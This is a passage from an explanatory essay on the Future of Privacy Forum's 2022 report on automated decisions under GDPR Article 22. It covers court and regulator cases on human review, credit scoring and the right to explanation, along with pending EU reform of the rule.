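# The Future of Privacy Forum's 2022 report on automated decisions under the GDPR

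## What the report is and the rule it examines

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) surveys how European courts and regulators have handled decisions that computers make about people, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which courier gets a shift, or whose benefit claim looks fraudulent. These cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR deals specifically with decisions that a machine makes alone. The report starts with that article and then turns to the rest of the GDPR, because much of people's protection from automated decisions comes from other provisions.

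The publisher, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), is a non-profit think tank founded in Washington in 2008. Much of its money comes from companies, many of them large technology firms, and the rest from foundations and public grants. Those companies have a stake in how regulators interpret the GDPR, which is a reason to check the report's interpretations against later rulings. The funding is less of a concern than it might be, because the report is based on public documents and its main conclusion is that the law applies more broadly than a company might hope.

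Sebastião Barros Vale, FPF's EU policy counsel, and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who ran its global privacy work, wrote the report, which FPF launched on 17 May 2022. In their overview, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, they explain that they wrote it because regulators had hardly enforced the rule on automated decisions before 2018, but cases then began to increase. FPF's launch announcement, *FPF Report*, lists three EU laws then under negotiation that the findings might inform: the AI Act, the Consumer Credits Directive and the Platform Workers Directive.

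### The sample and its limits

The report draws on 19 court rulings and more than 50 documents from data protection authorities (DPAs), the regulators that enforce the GDPR. The DPA documents are enforcement decisions, opinions on individual cases and general guidance. The material comes from 18 states of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It runs up to April 2022, and some of it predates the GDPR.

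Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected published judgments, decisions and guidelines, and filled in the facts from press releases, annual reports and news stories. They then summarised and compared the cases. Each case they discuss in detail has a number, so they can refer to it under several legal questions. One group of cases concerns schools and universities, and includes facial recognition at the gates, software that watches students during online exams, and the automated grades that replaced final exams during the pandemic. Others concern gig workers, credit scores, job applications, social benefits and tax fraud. A few fall outside these groups, including one about gun licences.

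A collection like this is good evidence of how enforcers reason. It shows which facts a court treats as decisive, which provisions a DPA turns to first, and where two authorities reach different conclusions about similar systems. It can't show how often organisations break the rule or how often anyone stops them, because public documents don't record how many automated decisions there were, how many people complained, or what happened to the complaints. A complaint that a company settles quietly leaves no public record. Twelve EEA states contribute nothing to the sample, which could mean that they had no cases or that their authorities published none.

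The report's "more than 70 cases" also combine judgments, which settle disputes after both sides have argued, with guidance documents, which set out what a regulator believes the law requires before any company has challenged that view. Counting both makes the body of tested law look larger than it was in 2022. FPF's statement that the GDPR had been "effectively applied to protect the rights of individuals" should be read with the same caution. The sample supports "applied", but published cases alone can't establish that the GDPR was effective across Europe.

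The report's main thesis holds despite these limits. The GDPR as a whole protects people subject to automated decisions, even when Article 22 does not apply, because courts and DPAs have applied its ordinary rules on lawfulness, fairness and transparency to those decisions. When they consider Article 22, they examine more and more carefully whether a human really took part in the decision and how the decision affects the person.

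Three days after the report's launch, its authors discussed the main cases with European data protection experts. In November 2022, FPF brought the findings into the debate on the EU's proposed AI Act. Michelakaki's *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay* describes a closed roundtable that FPF held in Brussels on 9 November with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The participants came from the European Parliament, data protection authorities, industry and civil society. Barros Vale argued there that GDPR cases on automated decisions could guide lawmakers when they later extended the Act's list of high-risk systems, and that the Act might offer redress where an AI system harms people without breaching the GDPR.

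Some participants asked whether the Act's requirements on human oversight would make Article 22 pointless. Others thought not, because the proposal required the makers of AI systems to build in the means of oversight but did not require the organisations using them to exercise it. The final Act, adopted in 2024, does require users of high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them. This differs from Article 22 because the people overseeing a system have no specific duty to an applicant it rejects.

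### Article 22 step by step

Paragraph 1 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The decision must be about an individual, and the processing must be of personal data. It can include profiling, which means using a person's data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their creditworthiness. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna call a decision that meets all of these conditions "qualifying ADM", where ADM stands for automated decision-making.

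The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a lender's program rejects an applicant and no employee looks at the file, the decision is qualifying ADM. If the program drafts a recommendation, and a loan officer studies the file and decides for herself, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 22 also doesn't normally apply when a streaming service picks a film for a subscriber with no human involved, because the choice has too little effect on the subscriber.

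Paragraph 2 then lifts the rule in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where the controller relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Paragraph 4 sets a tighter limit for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. A controller may base a qualifying decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and safeguards are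 required in both cases.

Our lender has three options. It can put a loan officer back into the process, in which case Article 22 no longer applies. It can ask applicants for explicit consent. Or it can argue that the automated decision is necessary for the loan contract, which is difficult because a human could assess the application instead. Joint guidelines issued by Europe's DPAs in 2018 say that automated decision-making isn't necessary if a less intrusive and equally effective method exists. A controller can argue that the volume of applications makes human review impractical, but it must provide evidence.

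The rule goes back to France's first data protection law, of 1978. That law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public bodies and companies from basing a decision solely on such a profile. The EU took up the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced. The Directive covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or reliability, with exceptions for contracts and for laws with safeguards. The GDPR added an exception for explicit consent and backed the rule, which had seldom been used, with larger fines and stronger regulators.

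### A prohibition or a right to invoke

The 1978 French law was phrased as a ban, whereas the 1995 Directive and Article 22 of the GDPR refer to a right. That wording left lawyers arguing over what a controller may do when nobody has complained.

On one view, Article 22 works like a right to object. A controller may make automated decisions about a person without needing an exception until that person invokes the right. The GDPR's text gives this view some support, because Article 22 uses the word "right", sits in the chapter on the rights of individuals, and shares a section with the right to object to data processing.

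On the other view, Article 22 is a prohibition phrased as a right. A controller needs one of the exceptions before it makes any automated decision, whether or not anyone complains. The consent exception is a good argument for this view, because a controller would have little reason to collect explicit consent if automated decisions were lawful until the person affected objected. The recitals also support it, because the statement that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases would make little sense if such decisions were allowed anyway.

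The difference between a right that people must invoke and a prohibition matters in practice because a person turned down for a flat or a job often doesn't know that a program made the choice, and so can't object to it. A prohibition protects everyone in principle, whether or not they know about the decision. But it also means that a controller with no valid exception is acting unlawfully towards every person its system handles, including those who were happy with a quick answer.

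FPF found that DPAs treated Article 22 as a prohibition. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that reading than independent conclusions would be, because the joint guidelines of 2018 had already adopted it. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed the reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

### Attempts to change the rule

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 of the UK's own version of the GDPR with four new articles. Organisations there may now make most significant decisions without human involvement, on almost any of the lawful grounds for processing personal data. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Safeguards that Article 22 attaches to the exceptions to its prohibition are therefore now the general rule in Britain,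 and restrictions close to the old ones remain only for decisions that use sensitive data. The British material in the FPF report shows how authorities interpreted a provision that no longer exists there.

In the EU, changes to Article 22 are still only a proposal. In November 2025, the European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws meant to cut compliance costs. The first of its two proposed changes to Article 22 would rewrite the opening, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when a controller may make them. Logically, this would change little, and it would even settle the old dispute in the DPAs' favour, since a controller that may decide by machine only under listed conditions may not do so otherwise. But the article would no longer be worded as an individual right, which could matter because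 courts tend to read rights broadly and the exceptions to them narrowly.

The second change matters more in practice. Under the Commission's text, a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. The lender would still have to show that it needs a decision on creditworthiness before it signs a loan contract, but not that the decision needs to be automated. Under the proposal, the controller should still use the less intrusive of equally effective automated solutions, but the comparison would not include a decision by a loan officer.

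There is a reasonable case for this. A person could make almost any decision that a program makes, only more slowly, so a strict test of necessity leaves almost nothing of an exception that legislators deliberately wrote into the law. Companies then fall back on consent, which is often a formality when the customer has to tick the box to get the loan. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would stay, and someone with a bad result could still demand human intervention. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) argues more broadly that regulators' "maximalist readings" of EU data law made reform necessary.

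The proposed change, however, would move human involvement from before the decision to after it, and only for people who know enough to ask. People would lose much of the protection they have when the rule is read as a prohibition. Companies also have more control over the contract exception than over the others, because they usually draft the contract. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, objects to the whole proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls for better enforcement, support for regulators and, where necessary, clearer duties, without reopening basic safeguards. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

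The objection to the contract change seems stronger than the case for it in decisions about work, housing and credit, where a person can rarely refuse such a contract and a later review may come too late to help. The case for the change is better for low-stakes contracts with many competing providers, but many of those decisions would not be significant enough to fall under Article 22.

The proposal must now pass the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament. Early in 2026 the Council seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to keep the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text of 21 May, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions in recital 38, which reverses the Commission's rewording.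 But the same recital appears to keep the looser reading of the contract exception, including the statement that a human's ability to take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, has much the same wording.

The Council dropped half of the change and seems to have kept the half with more practical effect. The size of that effect depends on the articles, because a recital guides how an article is read but cannot override it. If the contract wording ends up only in recital 38, a lender could cite it in court, and a DPA could reply that the word "necessary" in Article 22 has not changed. Barczentewicz complains that the Council habitually trims the statute and "fattens the recitals", leaving regulators to decide what the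 result means. Business groups are also unhappy. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections it describes concern cookie rules. Automated decisions don't seem to have been in dispute by then. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, the use of data to train AI, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but neither White nor Rudl mentions Article 22. The June draft therefore remains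 the best guide to what the governments want from Article 22.

Parliament is further behind. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled amendments, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of them on the GDPR and the EU's separate rules for electronic communications. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions start negotiating a common text. The heads of government had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. In the meantime, Article 22 applies across the EU as it did when Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna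 surveyed it.

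## When a decision counts as solely automated and significant

Because Article 22 applies only to decisions that are both solely automated and significant, controllers tend to argue that an employee was involved, that the consequences were minor, or both.

### Human involvement

The easiest way around Article 22 would be to have an employee click "approve" on whatever the program proposes. The DPAs' joint guidelines of 2018 closed off that route by saying that a token gesture doesn't count. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, a set of slides on their findings, list what courts and DPAs examine to tell a real review from a token one:

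- whether the reviewer has the authority and the competence to change the result
- the organisation's structure, reporting lines and chain of approval
- its internal policies and procedures
- whether staff training covers what to consider beyond the program's recommendation

All of these are facts about the organisation rather than the software, so Article 22 can apply to a program in one office but not to the same program in another. They are also indirect evidence. For example, a training manual shows what an employer told its staff to do, but an enforcer has to infer from it what they did.

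In 2021, the Portuguese DPA considered a university's plan to monitor online exams with Respondus, a program that locks down a student's browser and records the student by webcam. The software analysed each student's behaviour and rated how suspicious it looked, and a lecturer then decided whether to act. The DPA wasn't satisfied that the lecturer was the real decision-maker, because the university had given lecturers no guidance on interpreting the ratings, and without it they might routinely confirm them. The DPA warned the university that its plans were likely to breach the GDPR.

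In February 2020, however, the District Court of The Hague rejected a challenge to the e-Screener, which gun-licence applicants in the Netherlands must complete, holding that the licensing decision was not solely automated. The e-Screener is a computerised questionnaire that checks for psychological risk factors, but the police weighed the result alongside their own enquiries and made the decision themselves. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna note that the police also had a lawful ground for processing the data, because Dutch law requires the screening.

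In both cases a human made the final decision. But the police had other information about the applicant and an established procedure for using it, while the lecturer had only a recording and a rating, with no standard for judging either. A reviewer who has no basis for questioning the machine's output can do little except accept it.

It also matters at which stage humans are involved. *Facial Recognition — Credit Scoring*, a chapter of the FPF report, describes software that the government of Saxony, a German state, wanted to use to rank job applicants. The ranking alone would determine who got an interview. People would presumably have conducted the interviews, but Saxony's DPA still considered this qualifying ADM because nobody would have looked properly at the applicants whom the software ranked too low to get one.

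The longest dispute over human involvement concerns jobseekers in Austria. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set out the facts in a later judgment. From 2016 the public employment service developed a program to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a given number of days within a set period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, career history, the local job market and how long the person had been registered. It then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and this placement influenced the support they could get. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final choice of group. All advisers would have had to use the program from January 2021.

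In August 2020 the Austrian DPA prohibited the system unless the service could show a suitable legal basis. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the guidelines did not bind the service, and the DPA thought some advisers might rely on the score alone. It also argued that advisers with shorter appointments would adopt the score routinely. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, citing the guidelines and the training. The court said the argument about shorter appointments concerned whether the service enforced its own rules and had no bearing on whether the system was lawful.

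This was where the case stood when FPF published its report. Under the court's approach, an organisation could satisfy the enforcers' list on paper by writing the right instructions, training its staff, and treating any gap between instructions and practice as a separate problem. The case continued after the report, and its later stages depended on a judgment about credit scores.

### Significant effects

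Legal effects are fairly easy to identify. A decision that cancels a contract or stops a benefit changes someone's legal position. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Under the 2018 guidelines, it matters whether the decision influences a person's behaviour or choices, affects them for a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. In the cases Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected, enforcers also considered whether the decision used sensitive data or inferences about the person, the decision's immediate consequences, and whether the person lost money or the chance to earn it.

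The report's main examples are the Amsterdam District Court's March 2021 judgments on Uber and Ola, ride-hailing companies with European headquarters in the Netherlands. Drivers, most of them British, wanted to know how the companies' programs treated them. Because the right to an explanation was tied to Article 22, the court had to examine each automated process separately.

Ola's program deducted money from drivers for trips that it classed as invalid. The court held that this was qualifying ADM, because no human was involved and the driver bore a financial penalty. Uber's matching of drivers with passengers was also automated, but the court found that the drivers hadn't shown that it affected them significantly. Short automatic blocks on Uber accounts didn't qualify either, because they had no lasting effect. Permanent account closures for suspected fraud obviously had a serious effect,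 but the court accepted Uber's explanation that members of its risk team had investigated and made the decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in closing drivers' accounts. Uber hadn't explained the reviewers' qualifications, and the reviewers hadn't spoken to the drivers. The court also held that allocating trips and setting fares affected drivers significantly, because their income depended on both. It found that Ola's earnings profiles and fraud scores fell within Article 22 as well.

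The 2021 court had looked at single decisions, and one missed trip has little effect on a driver. The appeal court considered how an allocation system affects someone who works under it every day. That seems the better approach for any system that makes many small decisions about the same person, since otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by dividing a large decision into small ones. The appeal court also expected Uber to prove that its review was real. This may matter more in practice than refining the criteria, because only the company knows what its reviewers do.

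### One refused loan under three approaches

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A credit agency calculates the probability that she will repay and sends the bank a low score. A loan officer sees the score and turns her down. The agency didn't decide whether to grant the loan, and the bank doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the view that credit scoring was an automated decision under Article 22's predecessor only if the responsible body acted on the score alone, without examining the case further. The rule did not apply if the score was merely the basis for a decision that a human still had to make. A loan applicant's case would therefore fail if a loan officer made the decision, unless she could show that the officer had relied on the score alone.

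The Finnish DPA took a different approach to credit decisions in an April 2019 case about Svea Ekonomi, a finance company that automatically excluded applicants above a certain age from further assessment. The DPA held that this exclusion was itself a decision under Article 22. It also held that such a filter could not be necessary for a loan contract, because age alone does not show whether someone is able or willing to pay. To rely on the contract exception, the company would have had to consider the applicant's financial position too.

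Under the Finnish approach, the first question for our applicant is whether the low score ended her application automatically, before the loan officer could consider anything else. If it did, the refusal was an automated decision, and the bank has to show that the information behind the score was relevant to her ability to repay. Payment history probably would be, and age would not. The Finnish and German views are closer than *Facial Recognition — Credit Scoring* suggests. Svea Ekonomi's age limit worked without further examination, so it might well have failed the German test. The Finnish decision adds the requirement that the data be relevant.

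Neither approach covers an agency that supplies a score for another company's decision. The CJEU considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly outlined its method, but said its clients made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could already be an automated decision.

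The Court of Justice said that SCHUFA's scoring could itself count as a solely automated decision with significant effects, because it met three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court read that term broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring clearly did. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, and the Court of Justice concluded that a score with such a determining role affects the person significantly. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies.

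The Court supported this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If only the bank were treated as taking a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't have the information. An industry could then avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

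The SCHUFA ruling settled the main question on credit scoring that the FPF report had left open. The report found no uniform practice on whether scoring counted as qualifying ADM, and it listed the Wiesbaden case as pending. A credit agency can no longer rely on the involvement of a bank's loan officer to avoid Article 22. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the agency must now comply with Article 22 as well as the lender.

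The judgment also changed how the two tests fit together. In the cases FPF described, enforcers identified the final decision and asked whether a human had really made it. The Court of Justice instead examined the earlier calculation of the score, which is always solely automated, and asked how much it determined what happened next. Human involvement still matters, but now as evidence of how much influence the score has. A loan officer who weighs income, savings and employment, and who often lends to people with poor scores, can still keep the score from being a decision, but merely being able to do so is not enough.

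SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and the Court's reasoning depended partly on that. A bank that calculates its own scores holds all the information, so the gap in protection would be smaller. Even so, authorities soon extended the reasoning. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's DPA on the day of the judgment compared AI systems that prepare decisions for people to credit agencies. Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied SCHUFA to the Austrian jobseeker system, where the same public body produced the score and made the decision.

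### How much reliance is "strong"

The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, and as Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the score counted as a decision because of that finding. The Court did not say what percentage of low scores must lead to refusal, or how this should be proved. Other courts have to make their own findings, and they disagree about which facts they need to establish.

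PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split among German courts. The Leipzig Regional Court accepted an abstract risk that the score would determine a lender's decision, but higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg require proof specific to the individual case. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) expressly states that the mere possibility of influence is not enough.

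Austria's highest administrative court has also applied the test strictly. A case it decided in June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) concerned a mail-order company that had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A poor score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this possibility entitled him to an explanation from the credit agency. The higher court disagreed, because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about him, let alone that the score had determined it.

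Under the strict approach, Article 22 still has some force when a particular refusal can be traced to a score. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian DPA ruled against KSV1870, a credit agency, after an energy supplier automatically rejected a customer based on the agency's assessment. The DPA restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more about it.

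It is reasonable to require that somebody took a decision about the person. OQ had been refused a loan, and the Court of Justice never said that an unused score in a database was a decision. Making an applicant prove that the score determined her own refusal is less reasonable, because she can't see the bank's file and the Court itself relied on evidence about how banks generally treat low scores. A workable compromise would be for her to show the refusal and the bank's usual practice, and for the agency or the bank to show that her case was different.

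Evidence of usual practice also needs care, because applicants with low scores may be refused for other reasons. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but 90 of those refused would have failed on income anyway. The score then changed very few results. It is more informative to look at applicants with a low score whose finances otherwise look sound. If the bank nearly always refuses them as well, it draws strongly on the score.

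The credit agency has a harder problem because whether its score counts as a decision depends on what its client does afterwards. Article 22 prohibits a decision from the outset, so the agency needs to know the answer before it sends the score out. It can ask clients to promise not to rely mainly on the score, but such a promise proves little unless somebody checks. A court can apply the "draws strongly" test when it reviews a refusal using the lender's records, but the test is a poor rule for planning a business.

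### Deference to the machine

People who work with a program that is usually right tend to stop questioning it, a habit known as automation bias. This complicates any test that depends on human involvement, because an employee may have full authority to overrule the program but never do so.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof took account of this when the Austrian jobseeker case reached it in December 2023. It held that leaving the final decision to advisers did not rule out an automated decision, since the banks in SCHUFA had also made the final decision. Training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still determine a jobseeker's group. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them.

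In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cleared the system again, this time with more detailed findings. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, advisers had to interview each jobseeker first and depart from the score when they disagreed with it. They could see an explanation of the result and ask a colleague to check its plausibility. The program could not overwrite their corrections, and the service monitored how often they made them. Advisers also had instructions to consider motivation, debts and housing, which the program did not use. The DPA cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would do so.

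Some of those safeguards are much better than written instructions, especially monitoring corrections, which produces evidence of what reviewers do. But the compulsory, nationwide use that the DPA had feared never began, so the court was largely judging a design. The case can't show whether a busy adviser would have questioned the score, and no later evidence will. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service deleted everything connected with the project in 2020, lost most of an investment of about €2.5 million, and will not revive the project.

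Evidence from Britain suggests the DPA had reason to worry. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Keystone Law (2026). ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* adds that employers were using suitability scores to make hiring decisions, although many suppliers had not designed their tools for that. Thirty employers are a small sample, and interviews don't measure how often a recruiter overrules a score. Still, the finding matters because most of these employers thought a human was deciding and weren't trying to evade the law.

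A low rate of corrections doesn't prove that reviewers are merely approving whatever the program recommends, since a good program should seldom need correcting. Seeing what reviewers do when the program is wrong would be more informative. An organisation could test this by giving staff some deliberately faulty recommendations and counting how many they catch. Neither the GDPR nor the courts require such a test, but a controller with its results would have a much stronger case that its human review is meaningful than one with a training certificate.

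The oversight features that the AI Act requires in high-risk systems, which include most programs for credit scoring and recruitment, address the same weakness through design. They must let the people overseeing a system understand its output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. These features don't automatically take a system outside Article 22, because the Act requires that a person be able to intervene, while Article 22 depends on whether someone actually did so before the decision took effect. An overseer can meet the Act's requirements by watching a dashboard for signs of malfunction while the program rejects hundreds of applicants whose files nobody opens. And where an agency's score determines the result, an override button at the agency helps the applicant only if somebody there considers her case before the score goes out.

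## What people must be told about an automated decision

A rejected applicant can contest a decision only if she knows that a program made it and has some idea why. The GDPR gives her two ways to find out. First, a controller must tell people, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions about them, usually in a privacy notice. Article 13(2)(f) imposes this duty when the controller collects the data from the person herself, and Article 14(2)(g) does so when it gets the data from someone else. Second, Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the controller what data it holds on her and how it used that data.

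All three provisions require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, and about its significance and likely consequences for the person. A notice goes to everyone, usually before any decision, so it can describe only how the system works in general. An access request often comes after a decision, when there is a particular result to explain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* reports that courts and DPAs followed this distinction, requiring notices to cover the system's underlying logic, while people who requested access could expect an explanation of their own result.

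In the overview that ComplexDiscovery reprinted, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna say that people in practice have a right to a "high-level explanation" of the parameters behind a decision or profile. A person learns which factors counted and how they affected the result, but doesn't get the code.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

That finding bears on a debate that began before the GDPR applied. After the EU adopted the regulation in 2016, many commentators claimed it would entitle people to an explanation of any decision an algorithm made about them. Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed, arguing that people would get only "meaningful, but properly limited, information". The words "an explanation of the decision" appear in recital 71, which isn't binding, and the lawmakers left them out of the safeguards in Article 22(3). Article 15, which covers access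 requests, also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which cover notices. Wachter and colleagues argued that if this wording requires only a description of the system in a notice, it should require no more in an answer to an access request.

Scholars on the other side argued from the information's purpose that it is meaningful only if the person can use it. Article 22(3) lets her contest an automated decision, and she can't work out what to contest from a general account of credit scoring.

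The DPA decisions in the FPF report favour the second view. The Austrian DPA handled two access requests, one about a credit score and one about a marketing score, which predicts how a person will respond to advertising. It required the controllers to disclose the input variables, their effect on the score, and why the person received that score.

The Icelandic DPA's September 2020 decision on Creditinfo, a credit agency, shows that a short explanation can be adequate. A man complained that the agency hadn't explained his rating. According to the FPF chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*, Creditinfo had emailed him an account of how it assessed creditworthiness, named factors that had lowered his rating, and referred him to its website for more. The factors included his recent entries in a register of defaulters and his ownership link to a company on the same register.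 The DPA found this explanation sufficient, although it included no formula. He could check those two facts and dispute them if they were wrong.

In the main case on notices, the Swedish DPA fined the payments company Klarna in March 2022 for poor information on several subjects, including automated decisions, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Swedish DPA's Investigation of Klarna Bank AB*. The notices dated from March to June 2020, and Klarna has since changed them. In March 2024 the Stockholm Administrative Court of Appeal set the fine at 7.5 million kronor, about €730,000 when the DPA first imposed it. Lindahl's *The Klarna ruling clarifies the requirements surrounding the obligation to provide information* notes that the ruling is final but requires less of companies than the lower court had. A notice must make people aware of their rights but needn't explain each one, and it needn't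 name the countries outside the EEA to which data will go. The fine shows that a vague notice can be expensive, but because it covered several failings, it is weak evidence of how much companies must tell people about automated decisions.

### "At least in those cases"

FPF found that enforcers disagreed about which systems are covered by the duty to give people detailed information. Most, including the Amsterdam court in the Uber litigation, limited it to automated decision-making that qualifies under Article 22. A few, mainly data protection authorities, wanted controllers to explain the logic of any profiling. In their slides, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna call the Austrian marketing-score decision "an important outlier" because it applied the duty to a score that few people would say affects them as a refused loan does.

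A controller must disclose that it makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers and, "at least in those cases", must explain their logic. The dispute is over the quoted phrase. On the broad reading, "at least" sets a minimum, so the duty must also apply in other cases, and profiling is the obvious candidate. On the narrow reading, the sentence concerns only Article 22 decisions, and "at least" merely leaves controllers free to explain more. The DPAs' 2018 guidelines fit the narrow reading because they treat fuller information about other profiling as good practice.

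BDK Advokati's *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right* describes an Austrian case about a postal company that also published addresses and did direct marketing. The data protection authority thought the company's profiling had significant effects and ordered a full explanation. The Federal Administrative Court found no evidence of such effects and held that the company had to tell people who asked whether it profiled them, but did not have to explain how.

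The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, because the broad one leaves the additional cases undefined, and a company can't comply with a duty if it has to guess when the duty applies. The narrow reading has since prevailed in Austria, where the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in its June 2026 ruling on the mail-order customer, called it settled case law that the right to know the logic depends on an actual Article 22 decision.

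This is a problem for people like our loan applicant. She may need to know how the score works to show that it determined her refusal, but she has a right to that information only if it did. The rest of Article 15 helps a little, because she can ask for a copy of the data about her, including a score the agency generated, whether or not Article 22 applies.

### The Court of Justice's answer

In the Vienna case that FPF listed as pending in 2022, a phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian DPA ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

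That judgment became final, but CK got no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already said enough. CK challenged this before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the city's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what to enforce. It appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her input data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check her result.

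The court had reason to want the agency's explanation checked, because the very good credit standing shown in the information given to CK was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much an explanation must contain, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when the controller claims a trade secret.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this three years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It found that "meaningful" appears in some language versions of the GDPR as "useful" or "relevant" and in others as "significant", and it treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned from purpose, much as the critics of Wachter and colleagues had. A person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right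 to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that this arguably resolved the scholarly dispute. It did for qualifying ADM, but the Court confined its answer to such decisions, so the argument about "at least" remains technically open.

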